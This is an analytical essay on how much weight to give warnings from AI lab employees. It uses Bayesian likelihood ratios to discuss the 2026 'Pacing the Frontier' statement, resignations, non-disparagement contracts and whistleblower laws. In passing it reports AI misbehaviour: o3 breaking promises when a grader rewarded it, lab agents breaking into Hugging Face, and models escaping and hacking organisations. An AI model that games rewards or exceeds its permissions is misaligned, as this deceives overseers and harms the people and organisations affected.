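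A mathematics professor says that 8,051 is not a prime number, and a child says that it is. A listener who can't think of a factor has good reason to trust the professor. Then the professor adds that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Anyone who does the multiplication now knows that 8,051 is not prime, and it would make no difference if the child had supplied the factors.

In the language of probability, the argument has screened off the speaker's authority:

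P(claim | argument and speaker's rank) = P(claim | argument)

A speaker's rank is evidence because experts tend to have good reasons for what they say. Once a listener knows those reasons and can judge them, the rank adds nothing further, but only if the argument is complete, as it is with the two factors. An argument about superintelligence leaves out a great deal, and an experienced researcher is more likely than a newcomer to know of evidence against it. The speaker's rank is therefore still some evidence, and it is stronger evidence for listeners who can't follow the argument.

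A lab employee who warns that training makes models deceptive might cite only published papers, such as one by Højmark and colleagues, which found that a late version of OpenAI's o3 often broke its promises when the grader rewarded it for doing so. Anyone can read these papers, so a university scientist who cited them would make an equally good case. Working at the lab adds evidence only if the employee knows something the papers don't contain, for example that colleagues tried to repeat the experiment and failed.

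Ben cites a test of an unreleased model, so his listeners depend on him. Suppose the test gives an alarming result 80% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. Anyone who saw an alarming result for themselves would have a likelihood ratio of 4. But Ben's listeners have to allow for the chance that he misread the result or made it up. If he reports such results correctly 90% of the time, the probability that he reports an alarming one is

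- 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 if the danger is real
- 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 if it isn't

The ratio for Ben's report is about 2.8. If he is right only 60% of the time, it falls to about 1.3. A report on its own can't be stronger evidence than the result it describes. If the lab later publishes the alarming result, listeners should replace Ben's 2.8 with the result's own ratio of 4 rather than multiply the two, which would count one test twice.

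So a listener should give Ben's word more weight than Ana's, but his mistakes would also be harder to catch. He can reduce this problem by giving details that others could check, such as the test's name and date and who else saw the result. The same standard applies to an executive who says unpublished tests show that a model is safe.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how quickly an insider's word can lose its value as evidence. Before OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible, an employee's statement to that effect would have been almost the only evidence available to the public. It would have added very little once outside investigators had published their findings.

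Many real warnings mix the two cases. When he signed the July request, Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind wrote that researchers can test whether an AI system behaves well but can't yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Outsiders can judge most of this themselves by looking for a published test and seeing whether it works. They can also infer from his position that he probably doesn't know of a better test that his company is keeping private.

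### Ten witnesses or one

Several insiders who say the same thing can be far stronger evidence than one. If ten insiders give independent testimony, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, the combined ratio is 1,024, but it is only 2 if nine of them are repeating the tenth.

Goldman proves this with a guru and a follower who believes whatever the guru believes. What the follower adds is

P(follower agrees | guru says so, claim true) ÷ P(follower agrees | guru says so, claim false)

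A blind follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 ÷ 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. Goldman points out that the same is true of someone who agrees only 80% of the time, if the figure is 80% in both cases. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if that person is more likely to disagree when the guru is wrong.

Someone who checks the guru's reasons might agree 90% of the time when the guru is right and 60% of the time when the guru is wrong. That person's agreement multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.5. Agreement from nine such people would bring the combined ratio to about 77, if each still contributed a factor of 1.5 after allowing for the others.

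| Ten witnesses who agree | Combined ratio | A probability of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| All independent, with a ratio of 2 each | 1,024 | 99% |
| One with a ratio of 2, nine who check the reasons | 77 | 90% |
| One with a ratio of 2, nine who repeat it | 2 | 18% |

Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind Goldman's proof is not true in general. One exception would be a follower who chose this guru after carefully comparing ten others. That choice reflects a judgement about the guru's reliability, and a listener could learn something from it if the follower is good at choosing gurus.

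Witnesses can also fail to be independent even if they have never spoken to each other. If ten employees all saw the same alarming but faulty test, it misled all ten. In Ben's example, the combined ratio could never exceed 4, however many colleagues confirmed seeing the result. Goldman thinks people in one field extremely often take their views from the same third person. This weakens reassurance as much as alarm, because a hundred engineers who learned from the same few teachers that the risk is negligible do not provide a hundred separate checks.

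For the same reason, he refuses to settle disputes by counting the people on each side. He says that if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he still wouldn't be inclined to think a novice should believe the creationists. A smaller group's agreement can be stronger evidence if its members are more reliable and formed their opinions more independently.

### What the signers of *Pacing the Frontier* said

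The largest public statement by lab employees, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. It reports that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and warns of "a real risk" that AI's abilities will then grow faster than people can understand or control. It adds that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no tools for slowing down together. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development at the frontier.

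Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. The text never mentions extinction and gives no probability or date.

The signers include Dario Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They also include a recruiter, a network engineer and people who work in sales. In a copy of the list from the first day, 267 of the 1,134 signatures are anonymous, so readers can't judge what those people knew. By 2 August the list had 1,324 signatures (Willison 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

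Andrew Trask divided the number of signatures from each company by its number of employees on LinkedIn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the results in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

| Employer | Share who signed | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google and DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

Only the Anthropic figure looks reliable. The company had 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026), which would make the share of staff who signed about 10%. LinkedIn's number for OpenAI is probably much too high. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March and planned to reach 8,000, so between 4% and 8% may have signed. The Google row seems to compare signers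 from all of Google, some of whom work in its cloud business, with the staff of DeepMind alone.

At every company, most employees didn't sign, but the count doesn't show why. Some may have disagreed, and others may never have heard of the statement or may have preferred to stay out of it.

The signatures are also far from independent. Anthropic's employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their own chief executive. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the statement's wording. The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement and that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported it.

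Multiplying the signatures' likelihood ratios would be a serious mistake, because it treats them as separate pieces of evidence. If each of the 1,324 signatures had a ratio of only 1.01, barely more than no evidence, and all were independent, their combined ratio would be over 500,000. A reader who started at a probability of one in a thousand would end up almost certain, which a petition doesn't justify.

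The statement is better evidence for some of its claims than for others. Chief scientists know whether their companies think they are close to automating research, and they know about the pressure to keep up with rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz similarly reads the company's later filing for its share sale to mean that Anthropic will not limit the pace of development on its own. But the signers' claim that AI could get beyond human control is a forecast, and the companies could be too optimistic about automation.

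A signature doesn't show what the signer believes about extinction. Mowshowitz considers this deliberate and wise, because people could sign without accepting any particular view of the danger. The signers' comments show how widely their views differed. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must slow the race "to survive". His colleague Dean Ball didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan. Another colleague, Vie McCoy, opposed stopping and looked forward to a galaxy shared with artificial superintelligences.

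Nate Soares, whose book predicts that superintelligence will kill everyone, welcomed the statement but thought it was too soft. He suspected that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of test environments, while some signers meant machines that multiply until they crush humanity. If he is right, the number of signatures measures agreement on the wording more than on the danger.

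A week later the US congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed the request. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, Gottheimer (2026) gave two reasons for new rules: "the serious warnings from the people building them", and recent incidents in which models had escaped and hacked real organisations. The incidents would be just as good a reason for new rules if no employee had signed the petition.

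Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September. The endorsements matter a great deal for what governments can now negotiate, but because they came so close together, they are hardly four separate judgements about the risk.

### How often insiders' warnings have been right

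If insiders' warnings in other fields usually proved right, we would have reason to start from a higher probability for warnings about AI. The famous cases suggest that they do. On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch, in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol advised against flying in the cold because the rubber seals in the company's booster rockets might fail. Managers overruled them. The seals failed, and all seven astronauts died.

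The engineers had examined seals from earlier flights, and the question was within their field. But the managers were insiders too. In an appendix to the official inquiry's report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two vehicles, a rate of about 1 in 68. A listener who trusted "the people who build it" could have been wrong by a factor of more than a thousand.

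The tobacco industry also had insiders on both sides. In 1994 the heads of seven American companies told Congress under oath that they believed nicotine was not addictive. The chief lawyer of one of them, Brown & Williamson, had written in 1963 that nicotine was addictive. In 1996 Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's former head of research, accused the company on television of manipulating nicotine's effects. The public didn't have to rely on his word alone, because leaked documents already supported much of the case against the industry.

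Both warnings were about existing products, and people could examine the seals and the documents. The warnings are good precedents for an employee's claim that a lab is hiding a test result, but much weaker ones for a forecast about a machine that nobody has built.

The best-known warnings are remembered because they were right. Far more people can name the Challenger disaster than a shuttle launch that went well after an engineer objected to it. Suppose experts issue 1,000 warnings and 50 prove correct. If the public remembers 80% of the correct ones and 2% of the others, it will remember 40 correct warnings and 19 false ones. Warnings will then seem to be right about two times in three, although only one in twenty was.

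People may also remember a correct warning as a false alarm if they acted on it and prevented the disaster. That happened with the Y2K computer bug, which programmers had spent years fixing.

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). In each case, critics said that governments had regulated something harmless. Hansen and Tickner judged that only four were clearly false alarms: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation, and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. This is good evidence that people call too many things false alarms. It doesn't mean that the other 84 warnings were right, because some cases were still undecided and in others no government had acted on the alarm. It also doesn't give a false alarm rate for warnings in general, because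 the sample began with critics' complaints. The agency's first volume, from 2001, has the opposite bias because it chose hazards to examine whether people could have acted sooner.

Complaints inside companies come closer to a complete sample, because an employer can log every one, including those that produce no result. NAVEX (2025), a company that runs reporting systems for employers, found that investigators at publicly traded companies confirmed 42% to 47% of reports, depending on the region. The Australian companies regulator, ASIC (2025), found large differences between companies.

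These rates suggest that a specific allegation by an employee deserves to be taken seriously before anyone has checked it, but they don't apply neatly to public warnings about AI. The median organisation in NAVEX's next survey received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in a year, according to *Whistleblowing* (2026). At that rate, a company of Anthropic's size would receive almost ninety a year, many of them about matters such as a rude manager. The employer usually investigates the reports itself, and an unconfirmed report may still be true. Most importantly, the reports allege that something has already happened, while no investigator can confirm a warning about what will happen in ten years.

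At least one of the labs' own warnings looks like a false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations on a large scale. It released the model in stages instead, and when it published the full version that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

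Critics have cited OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model in 2019 ever since as proof that labs raise false alarms. The delay counts against OpenAI's judgement of what that model could do in the wrong hands, though the company had presented it as a precaution and an experiment, and people did later use stronger models for spam and propaganda. Three people who worked at OpenAI at the time, Dario Amodei, Jack Clark and Ilya Sutskever, signed *Pacing the Frontier* seven years later. GPT-2 is part of their record on the near-term misuse of language models, along with whatever they have got right since. It has much less bearing on whether people could lose control of a far more capable system, which OpenAI did not warn about in 2019.

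## What resignations and silence can show

Many of the best-known warnings about AI came from people who were leaving a lab. The public hears such a warning only after an employee leaves and says publicly that AI is dangerous, and journalists or social media users spread the statement. Each of these steps filters out most cases, so the resignations people hear about are a small and unusual share of all departures.

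### Counting the warnings

Suppose 300 people leave a lab every year. If the risk of AI catastrophe is low, 1% of them warn the public about it when they leave. If the risk is high, 3% do. These rates are invented. Assuming for now that journalists report every warning, the public should expect three warnings a year if the risk is low and nine if it is high.

Suppose a reader learns only that somebody has resigned with a warning. The chance of at least one warning in a year is 1 − 0.99^300, or 95%, if the risk is low, and 1 − 0.97^300, or nearly 100%, if it is high. The likelihood ratio is about 1.05, so the reader should hardly change their mind, however senior the person. An exact count is much better evidence. With *k* warnings among 300 leavers, the ratio is

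3^*k* × (0.97 / 0.99)^(300 − *k*)

| Warnings in a year | Chance if the risk is low | Chance if the risk is high | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 95% | Over 99.9% | 1.05 |
| Exactly three | 22.5% | 1.4% | 0.06 |
| Exactly nine | 0.26% | 13.4% | 52 |

A reader who starts with a 10% probability that the risk is high should raise it to 85% after nine warnings and lower it to below 1% after three. Three resignations, even if sincere and well publicised, would be evidence against high risk here, because more people would probably have resigned from a dangerous lab.

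A headline that nine researchers have quit in alarm is hard to interpret without knowing how many others quit. If 900 people had left, nine warnings would be exactly the number expected under low risk, and the ratio would fall from 52 to about 1 in 4,000.

The figure of 52 is also correct only if each leaver decides alone whether to speak, and real leavers often don't. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August 2026, planning to explain his decision in more detail at some point. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that Jacob Coxon's resignation from the same company made him want to say more right away. If six of the nine imaginary leavers had spoken only because the other three did, and would have done so whatever the risk, the nine warnings should count as three. Three warnings are evidence of low risk if the 1%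 and 3% refer to people who speak up unprompted.

### How many people leave

Outsiders have to estimate the labs' turnover from public career profiles. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, tracked people the labs hired between 2021 and early 2023. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* gives the share still there two years later. The last column is based on the assumption that people left at a steady rate.

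| Lab | Still there after two years | Implied share leaving each year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 64% | 20% |

SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) puts attrition at twelve large technology companies at about 9% for engineers and 13% for sales staff and designers. Attrition at Anthropic and DeepMind is close to that range, so ordinary turnover is enough to explain most of their departures.

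*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports separate estimates that allow a rough check. They come from the firm Zeki Data and cover research and advanced engineering staff. In 2025 OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one who left, and Anthropic hired 22. OpenAI's research and engineering headcount has grown by about 97% a year and Anthropic's by 152%. OpenAI therefore gained a net 4.7 people for each departure, which at that growth rate implies that about 21% of the staff at the start of a year left during it. The same calculation for Anthropic gives about 7%.

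People mostly seem to leave for ordinary reasons. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan about rivals' cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Of the researchers and engineers who had left DeepMind in the previous year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, and those people are very unlikely to have objected to building advanced AI as such.

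Some of those who left may have been looking for a more careful employer. Fortune (2025) reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and Anthropic presents itself as the lab most concerned with safety. But Anthropic was also a fashionable young company whose value was rising fast, so we can't tell from this figure whether engineers moved out of concern about safety or out of ambition.

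### What the leavers said

News reports often list the well-known departures together, although the people gave very different reasons.

| Person | Left | Date | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google | May 2023 | To speak freely about the dangers of AI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | April 2024 | Lost confidence that OpenAI would handle human-level AI responsibly |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI | May 2024 | A new project |
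| Jan Leike | OpenAI | May 2024 | Products had taken priority over safety |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | February 2026 | Unclear |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT |
| Caitlin Kalinowski | OpenAI | 2026 | A deal with the Pentagon |
| Alex Turner | Google DeepMind | June 2026 | "Killer drones" |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic | August 2026 | To assess the labs from outside |
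| David Robinson | OpenAI | By October 2026 | A careless company culture |

Hinton's warning was a forecast. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he had come to think general AI was closer than he once believed, and that he put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. He disclosed no misconduct and said that Google had acted responsibly. His departure is good evidence that he was sincere, but his sincerity is little evidence that the forecast is accurate.

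Leike's complaint was easier to check. He and Sutskever had led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI far more capable than people. When he resigned, Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024). OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its computing power, and Fortune later reported that the team never got it. Saunders (2024), who had also resigned from OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers left after struggling to get the resources they needed.

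A lab that underfunds research it has called necessary is more dangerous than one that funds it properly, though we can't tell from this how dangerous either lab is. After resigning, Leike joined Anthropic, so he evidently thought a different company could do the work responsibly.

Sutskever's departure is harder to classify. Lichtenberg includes it among the safety-motivated exits, but Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, cautions that it was also part of a wider fight over OpenAI's leadership. In his farewell message, Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. That isn't strong evidence of safety either, because under OpenAI's exit terms at the time, former employees who criticized the company could still lose their shares.

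A list of resignations can hide the differences between them, as four departures in one week of February 2026 show. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* attributes them to ethical concerns. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" from several interconnected crises, not only AI, and he planned to study poetry. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that his letter didn't specify why he was leaving. Hitzig feared that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what people confide to ChatGPT. The other two were xAI co-founders who posted friendly goodbyes, and Elon Musk, who runs the company, suggested that he had pushed them out.

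Kalinowski and Turner resigned over military uses of AI, and Gizmodo connects Kalinowski's resignation with OpenAI's Pentagon deal. Someone who thinks AI could never threaten humanity might still refuse to help arm a drone, so these two departures have a likelihood ratio close to 1 for the claim that AI will end in catastrophe. Hitzig's complaint might count for slightly more. She argued that the need for revenue would push OpenAI to override its own rules on advertising, and if she is right, the same pressure could weaken its rules on safety.

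Robinson's objection, which he called a matter of culture, bears directly on catastrophe. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of OpenAI's most advanced models, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduces a passage in which he argued that OpenAI's method of releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures are getting bigger as the systems become more capable. If so, people can't count on early mistakes staying small enough to learn from. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he also feared that minds smarter than ours "might not do what we want them to".

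OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had done so on 28 September, days before Robinson's essay appeared, when it cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in alignment tests. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* reports the cancellation, and that Robinson had hired a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone. The firm may help explain the size of his audience, but it has no bearing on whether failures are growing. Outsiders could check that by comparing incidents from one year to the next.

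A crude estimate can be made of how often people who leave OpenAI and Anthropic warn of catastrophe. Applying the yearly leaving rates in the table of labs to OpenAI's 4,500 employees in March 2026 and Anthropic's 5,300 in September gives roughly 1,400 departures a year, though both companies were changing size so fast that the true figure could be quite different. In the year to early October 2026, the best-known people to leave either company with such a warning were Coxon, Benton, Robinson and, on a generous reading, Sharma. These four make up about 0.3% of the estimated departures.

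We can't conclude much from how low that looks beside the 1% and 3% in the example, because those figures were invented and nobody knows what rate to expect from a safe lab or a dangerous one. Some warnings may also have gone unnoticed. Most of the people who left had no special knowledge of the risk, so a count limited to safety researchers would be more informative. In the summer of 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's group working on the long-term dangers of AI had shrunk from about 30 people to about 16. At OpenAI's usual rate of turnover, a group of 30 would lose about five people in a year.

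Such a large difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Those people may have left because of the danger they saw, the quarrel over resources, or the aftermath of the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. John Schulman, a co-founder who left for Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment, said that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason.

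### Who gets heard

Some departing employees complain only to their colleagues. Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI, wrote in an internal farewell that his team was turning into the company's propaganda arm. Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* attributes the story to people who spoke to Wired. If they hadn't spoken, he would have looked as if he had left satisfied or indifferent.

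Some public warnings also reach far more people than others. Lichtenberg compares posts by three people resigning from a lab. Coxon's got over 100 million views within days, Leike's got 6.1 million, and Sharma's got roughly a million in its first two days. Leike was more senior than Coxon, and his message was similar. But by September 2026 most Americans opposed new data centres near their homes, and two colleagues still at Anthropic had publicly backed much of what Coxon said.

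Lichtenberg also cites the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who describe an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence about whether he is right. A cascade can also make warnings seem more frequent. If ten departing employees give warnings every year, and journalists report two of them in one year and eight in another, readers will see a fourfold increase although nothing has changed inside the labs.

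Whether outsiders notice a warning also depends on personal contacts. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a familiar sequence at technology companies in which idealistic employees run into obstacles, some of them turn to a reporter or an open letter, and the company then breaks up their team. Someone who knows no reporters and has few followers may issue the same warning and go unnoticed outside the company.

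Comparisons between labs need the same care. Fortune (2026) observes that until Coxon resigned, departing researchers had directed most of their public criticism at OpenAI and little at Anthropic. Anthropic may have been more careful, but it also lost a smaller share of its staff each year and had fewer employees for most of the period. One would therefore expect fewer of its departing staff to criticize it publicly even if it had been no more careful than OpenAI.

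### People who stay

Staying at an AI company doesn't show that an employee thinks AI is safe. Most insiders keep their jobs, and many who worry that AI could kill everyone say they have reasons to stay. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or more and calls that absurdly high. He says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the danger, according to SMARTmania, a Czech technology site.

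Benton describes former colleagues at Anthropic who are terrified by the systems they are building. They feel trapped because they think less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they go on. Others are not worried, or worry about something else. The writer Jasmine Sun has interviewed lab researchers at length off the record, and Qureshi summarises the motives she found. They include real optimism, a belief that the technology will come whatever anyone does, fear of ending up in a permanent underclass, and a wish to build a worthy successor to humanity.

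Staying is weak evidence of what an employee thinks. Suppose that in a given year 85% of employees who consider the risk high stay, as do 90% of those who consider it low. Staying then has a likelihood ratio of 0.94 (85/90) for the claim that a particular employee considers the risk high. Leaving has a ratio of 1.5, since 15% of the first group leave and 10% of the second.

People's work can also shape their beliefs. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, says he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. An employee who stays and sincerely calls the risk small may have reasoned in the same way. People who have built a career on warning may have the opposite bias, so it is worth checking the reasons both groups give.

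On 8 October 2026 Bengio published an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), asking safety-minded employees to resign. He argues that safety work inside the labs isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with making the next model easier to ship. He grants that employees have real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. He also has something to gain, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he tells his readers that LawZero needs time and people like them.

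His letter could change what later departures mean. If 40% of worried safety researchers now left within a year instead of 15%, while the others still left at 10%, a worried researcher would be 4 times as likely to leave as an unworried one and 0.67 times as likely to stay. Both leaving and staying would then be stronger evidence than before of what people in the labs believe.

More resignations wouldn't necessarily be stronger evidence of danger. Anyone can read Bengio's arguments, and if they would have persuaded the same researchers whatever those researchers had seen at work, the extra resignations add nothing to the arguments. A wave of departures in late 2026 could be due to a persuasive letter just as easily as a bad test result. A researcher who leaves would still add evidence by reporting something new from inside the lab, or by explaining why Bengio's reasons hadn't persuaded them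 until a particular event.

If few people leave, that won't show that the labs are safe either, because worried researchers may agree with Bengio about the danger but not that leaving reduces it. If many do follow him, a smaller share of the remaining staff will be worried. For example, if 40 people on a team of 100 are worried and 30 of them resign, the worried share falls from 40% to 14%, although nobody has changed their mind. A survey of the remaining 70 would look reassuring, and fewer people would be left to raise the alarm if things got worse.

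### Silence under constraint

Silence is evidence of safety only to the extent that people were free to speak. From at least 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The promise itself was confidential. Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave details to the journalist Kelsey Piper, who published the story in Vox. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, cites an estimate that the terms bound more than 500 people.

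Within days of Piper's report, Altman said that he was embarrassed and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. On 23 May the company told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise, unless it had made the same promise to them.

A contract that stops people from speaking after they leave can make their silence nearly worthless as reassurance without reducing the value of a warning. Suppose 300 people leave the imaginary lab, all of them free to speak, and none gives a warning. Their silence divides the odds that the risk is high by more than 450. If a contract stops nine in ten of those who would have spoken, the rates of warning fall from 1% and 3% to 0.1% and 0.3%, and the same silence divides the odds by only about 1.8. A warning from one person who breaks the contract still multiplies the odds by 3, because the contract has cut both rates by the same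 proportion.

When a company lifts a restriction on speaking, outsiders can see whether people begin to talk. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared twelve days after OpenAI released its former staff from such a restriction. Seven of the letter's thirteen signers had left OpenAI. They were little more than 1% of the 500 former staff, though most of the 500 may never have had the chance to sign. Some pressure to stay silent also remained. According to the pseudonymous writer Gwern, OpenAI could still forbid former employees to sell their shares as late as July 2025.

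Employees still have ordinary confidentiality duties, which restrict facts more than opinions. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who has worked at Anthropic, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that lab employees are "pretty open about what they think", mostly on Twitter, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He was talking mainly about AI's effects on jobs and democracy, but employees have also been open about how likely they think extinction is. A researcher can usually publish that estimate without revealing a company secret, whereas publishing the result of an internal safety test could reveal one. The public therefore hears many forecasts from insiders but few of the facts that only insiders know.

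A planned sale of shares can further limit what a company and its employees say in public. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed a draft for a public offering. The notice was brief, and the rule it was issued under allows a company to say little more. American securities law restricts publicity before an offering so that companies don't promote their shares outside the official prospectus. These restrictions apply to the company and people who speak for it, and they don't forbid researchers to hold views on human extinction. Still, cautious employees may prefer to say nothing until the sale is over, so silence from Anthropic's staff that summer would have been poor evidence that they were unworried.

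In September, with the offering still pending, Evan Hubinger publicly said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. His colleague Samuel Marks also supported Coxon's account, as Lichtenberg reports. Securities law can even force a company to disclose risks, because investors can sue if its prospectus leaves out an important one. Anthropic's prospectus lists 88 risk factors, and the first is that its models have behaved, and may again behave, in unintended or misaligned ways, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

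Whistleblower laws are meant to make speaking safer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to punish employees who report certain dangers, or to silence them by contract. The law has three important limits:

- It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and not, for example, an engineer on another team who happens to see something.
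- The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law sets the bar for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
- It protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect an essay in a magazine.

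Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. The law offers little to someone who thinks superintelligence will probably kill everyone in ten years but knows of no specific danger at work today, and much more to an employee who has seen a hidden test result.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report AI dangers to regulators or Congress, and would void agreements to waive those rights. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

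Better protection should make silence more informative, but mainly to the officials who receive the reports, because an employee who uses the protected channel may never appear in the press. California's law partly makes up for this by requiring the attorney general to publish an anonymised summary of employees' reports every year from 2027. Outsiders will then have a count that doesn't depend on who resigned or which stories journalists chose to cover. AIWI is also running an anonymous survey with Coventry University on what keeps staff at six labs from raising concerns. Only volunteers will answer it, but they may include people who have neither resigned nor spoken out.

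### A sample that describes its own selection

In September 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research began publishing video interviews with current and former lab employees on frominside.ai. The first twelve interviewees had worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and several talked openly about human extinction. Palisade says it broadly agrees with Coxon.

According to SMARTmania, the makers say that they approached people through their own contacts, that those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. They had recorded 22 interviews and so far released 12. Only one of the 12 was with someone from Anthropic, Jeffrey Ladish, who had already left because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

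Palisade's interviews with twelve worried insiders can't show how common worry is. If the labs had 10,000 employees, 200 would fear extinction if the share were 2%, and 5,000 would if it were half. An interviewer with good contacts could find twelve in either case, so the existence of the interviews has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two possibilities. To learn the share, someone would have to survey a random sample from the labs' staff lists and report how many people refused to take part.

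The interviews are more useful for what individual people say. They show that some researchers with direct experience hold these views, and viewers can examine their reasons, including the reasons some give for staying. When asked whether talk of extinction is marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary.

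## How employment and money should change the weight

Mary Phuong's advice doesn't settle how suspicious her viewers should be. They may trust her too much if they ignore her salary, but they can use Bayes's rule to account for it without dismissing everything she says and losing whatever she knows.

### What a tie does to the evidence

A conflict of interest is a tie that gives a speaker a reason to say something whether or not it is true. Money is the obvious example, but loyalty, ambition and fear of looking foolish can have the same effect. Having a conflict of interest isn't misconduct, and people who have one often tell the truth.

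Rejecting a claim as false because of who makes it is a mistake logicians call a circumstantial *ad hominem*. A seller's interest in rain doesn't affect the weather, but it may affect how often the seller announces rain on dry days, and a listener needs to estimate how often that happens.

The three imaginary insiders below differ only in what they stand to gain. The last column is for a listener who initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk of AI catastrophe is high.

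| Speaker | Warns if the risk is high | Warns if it is low | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 60% | 10% | 6 | 40% |
| Gains by warning | 80% | 40% | 2 | 18% |
| Loses by warning | 30% | 2% | 15 | 63% |

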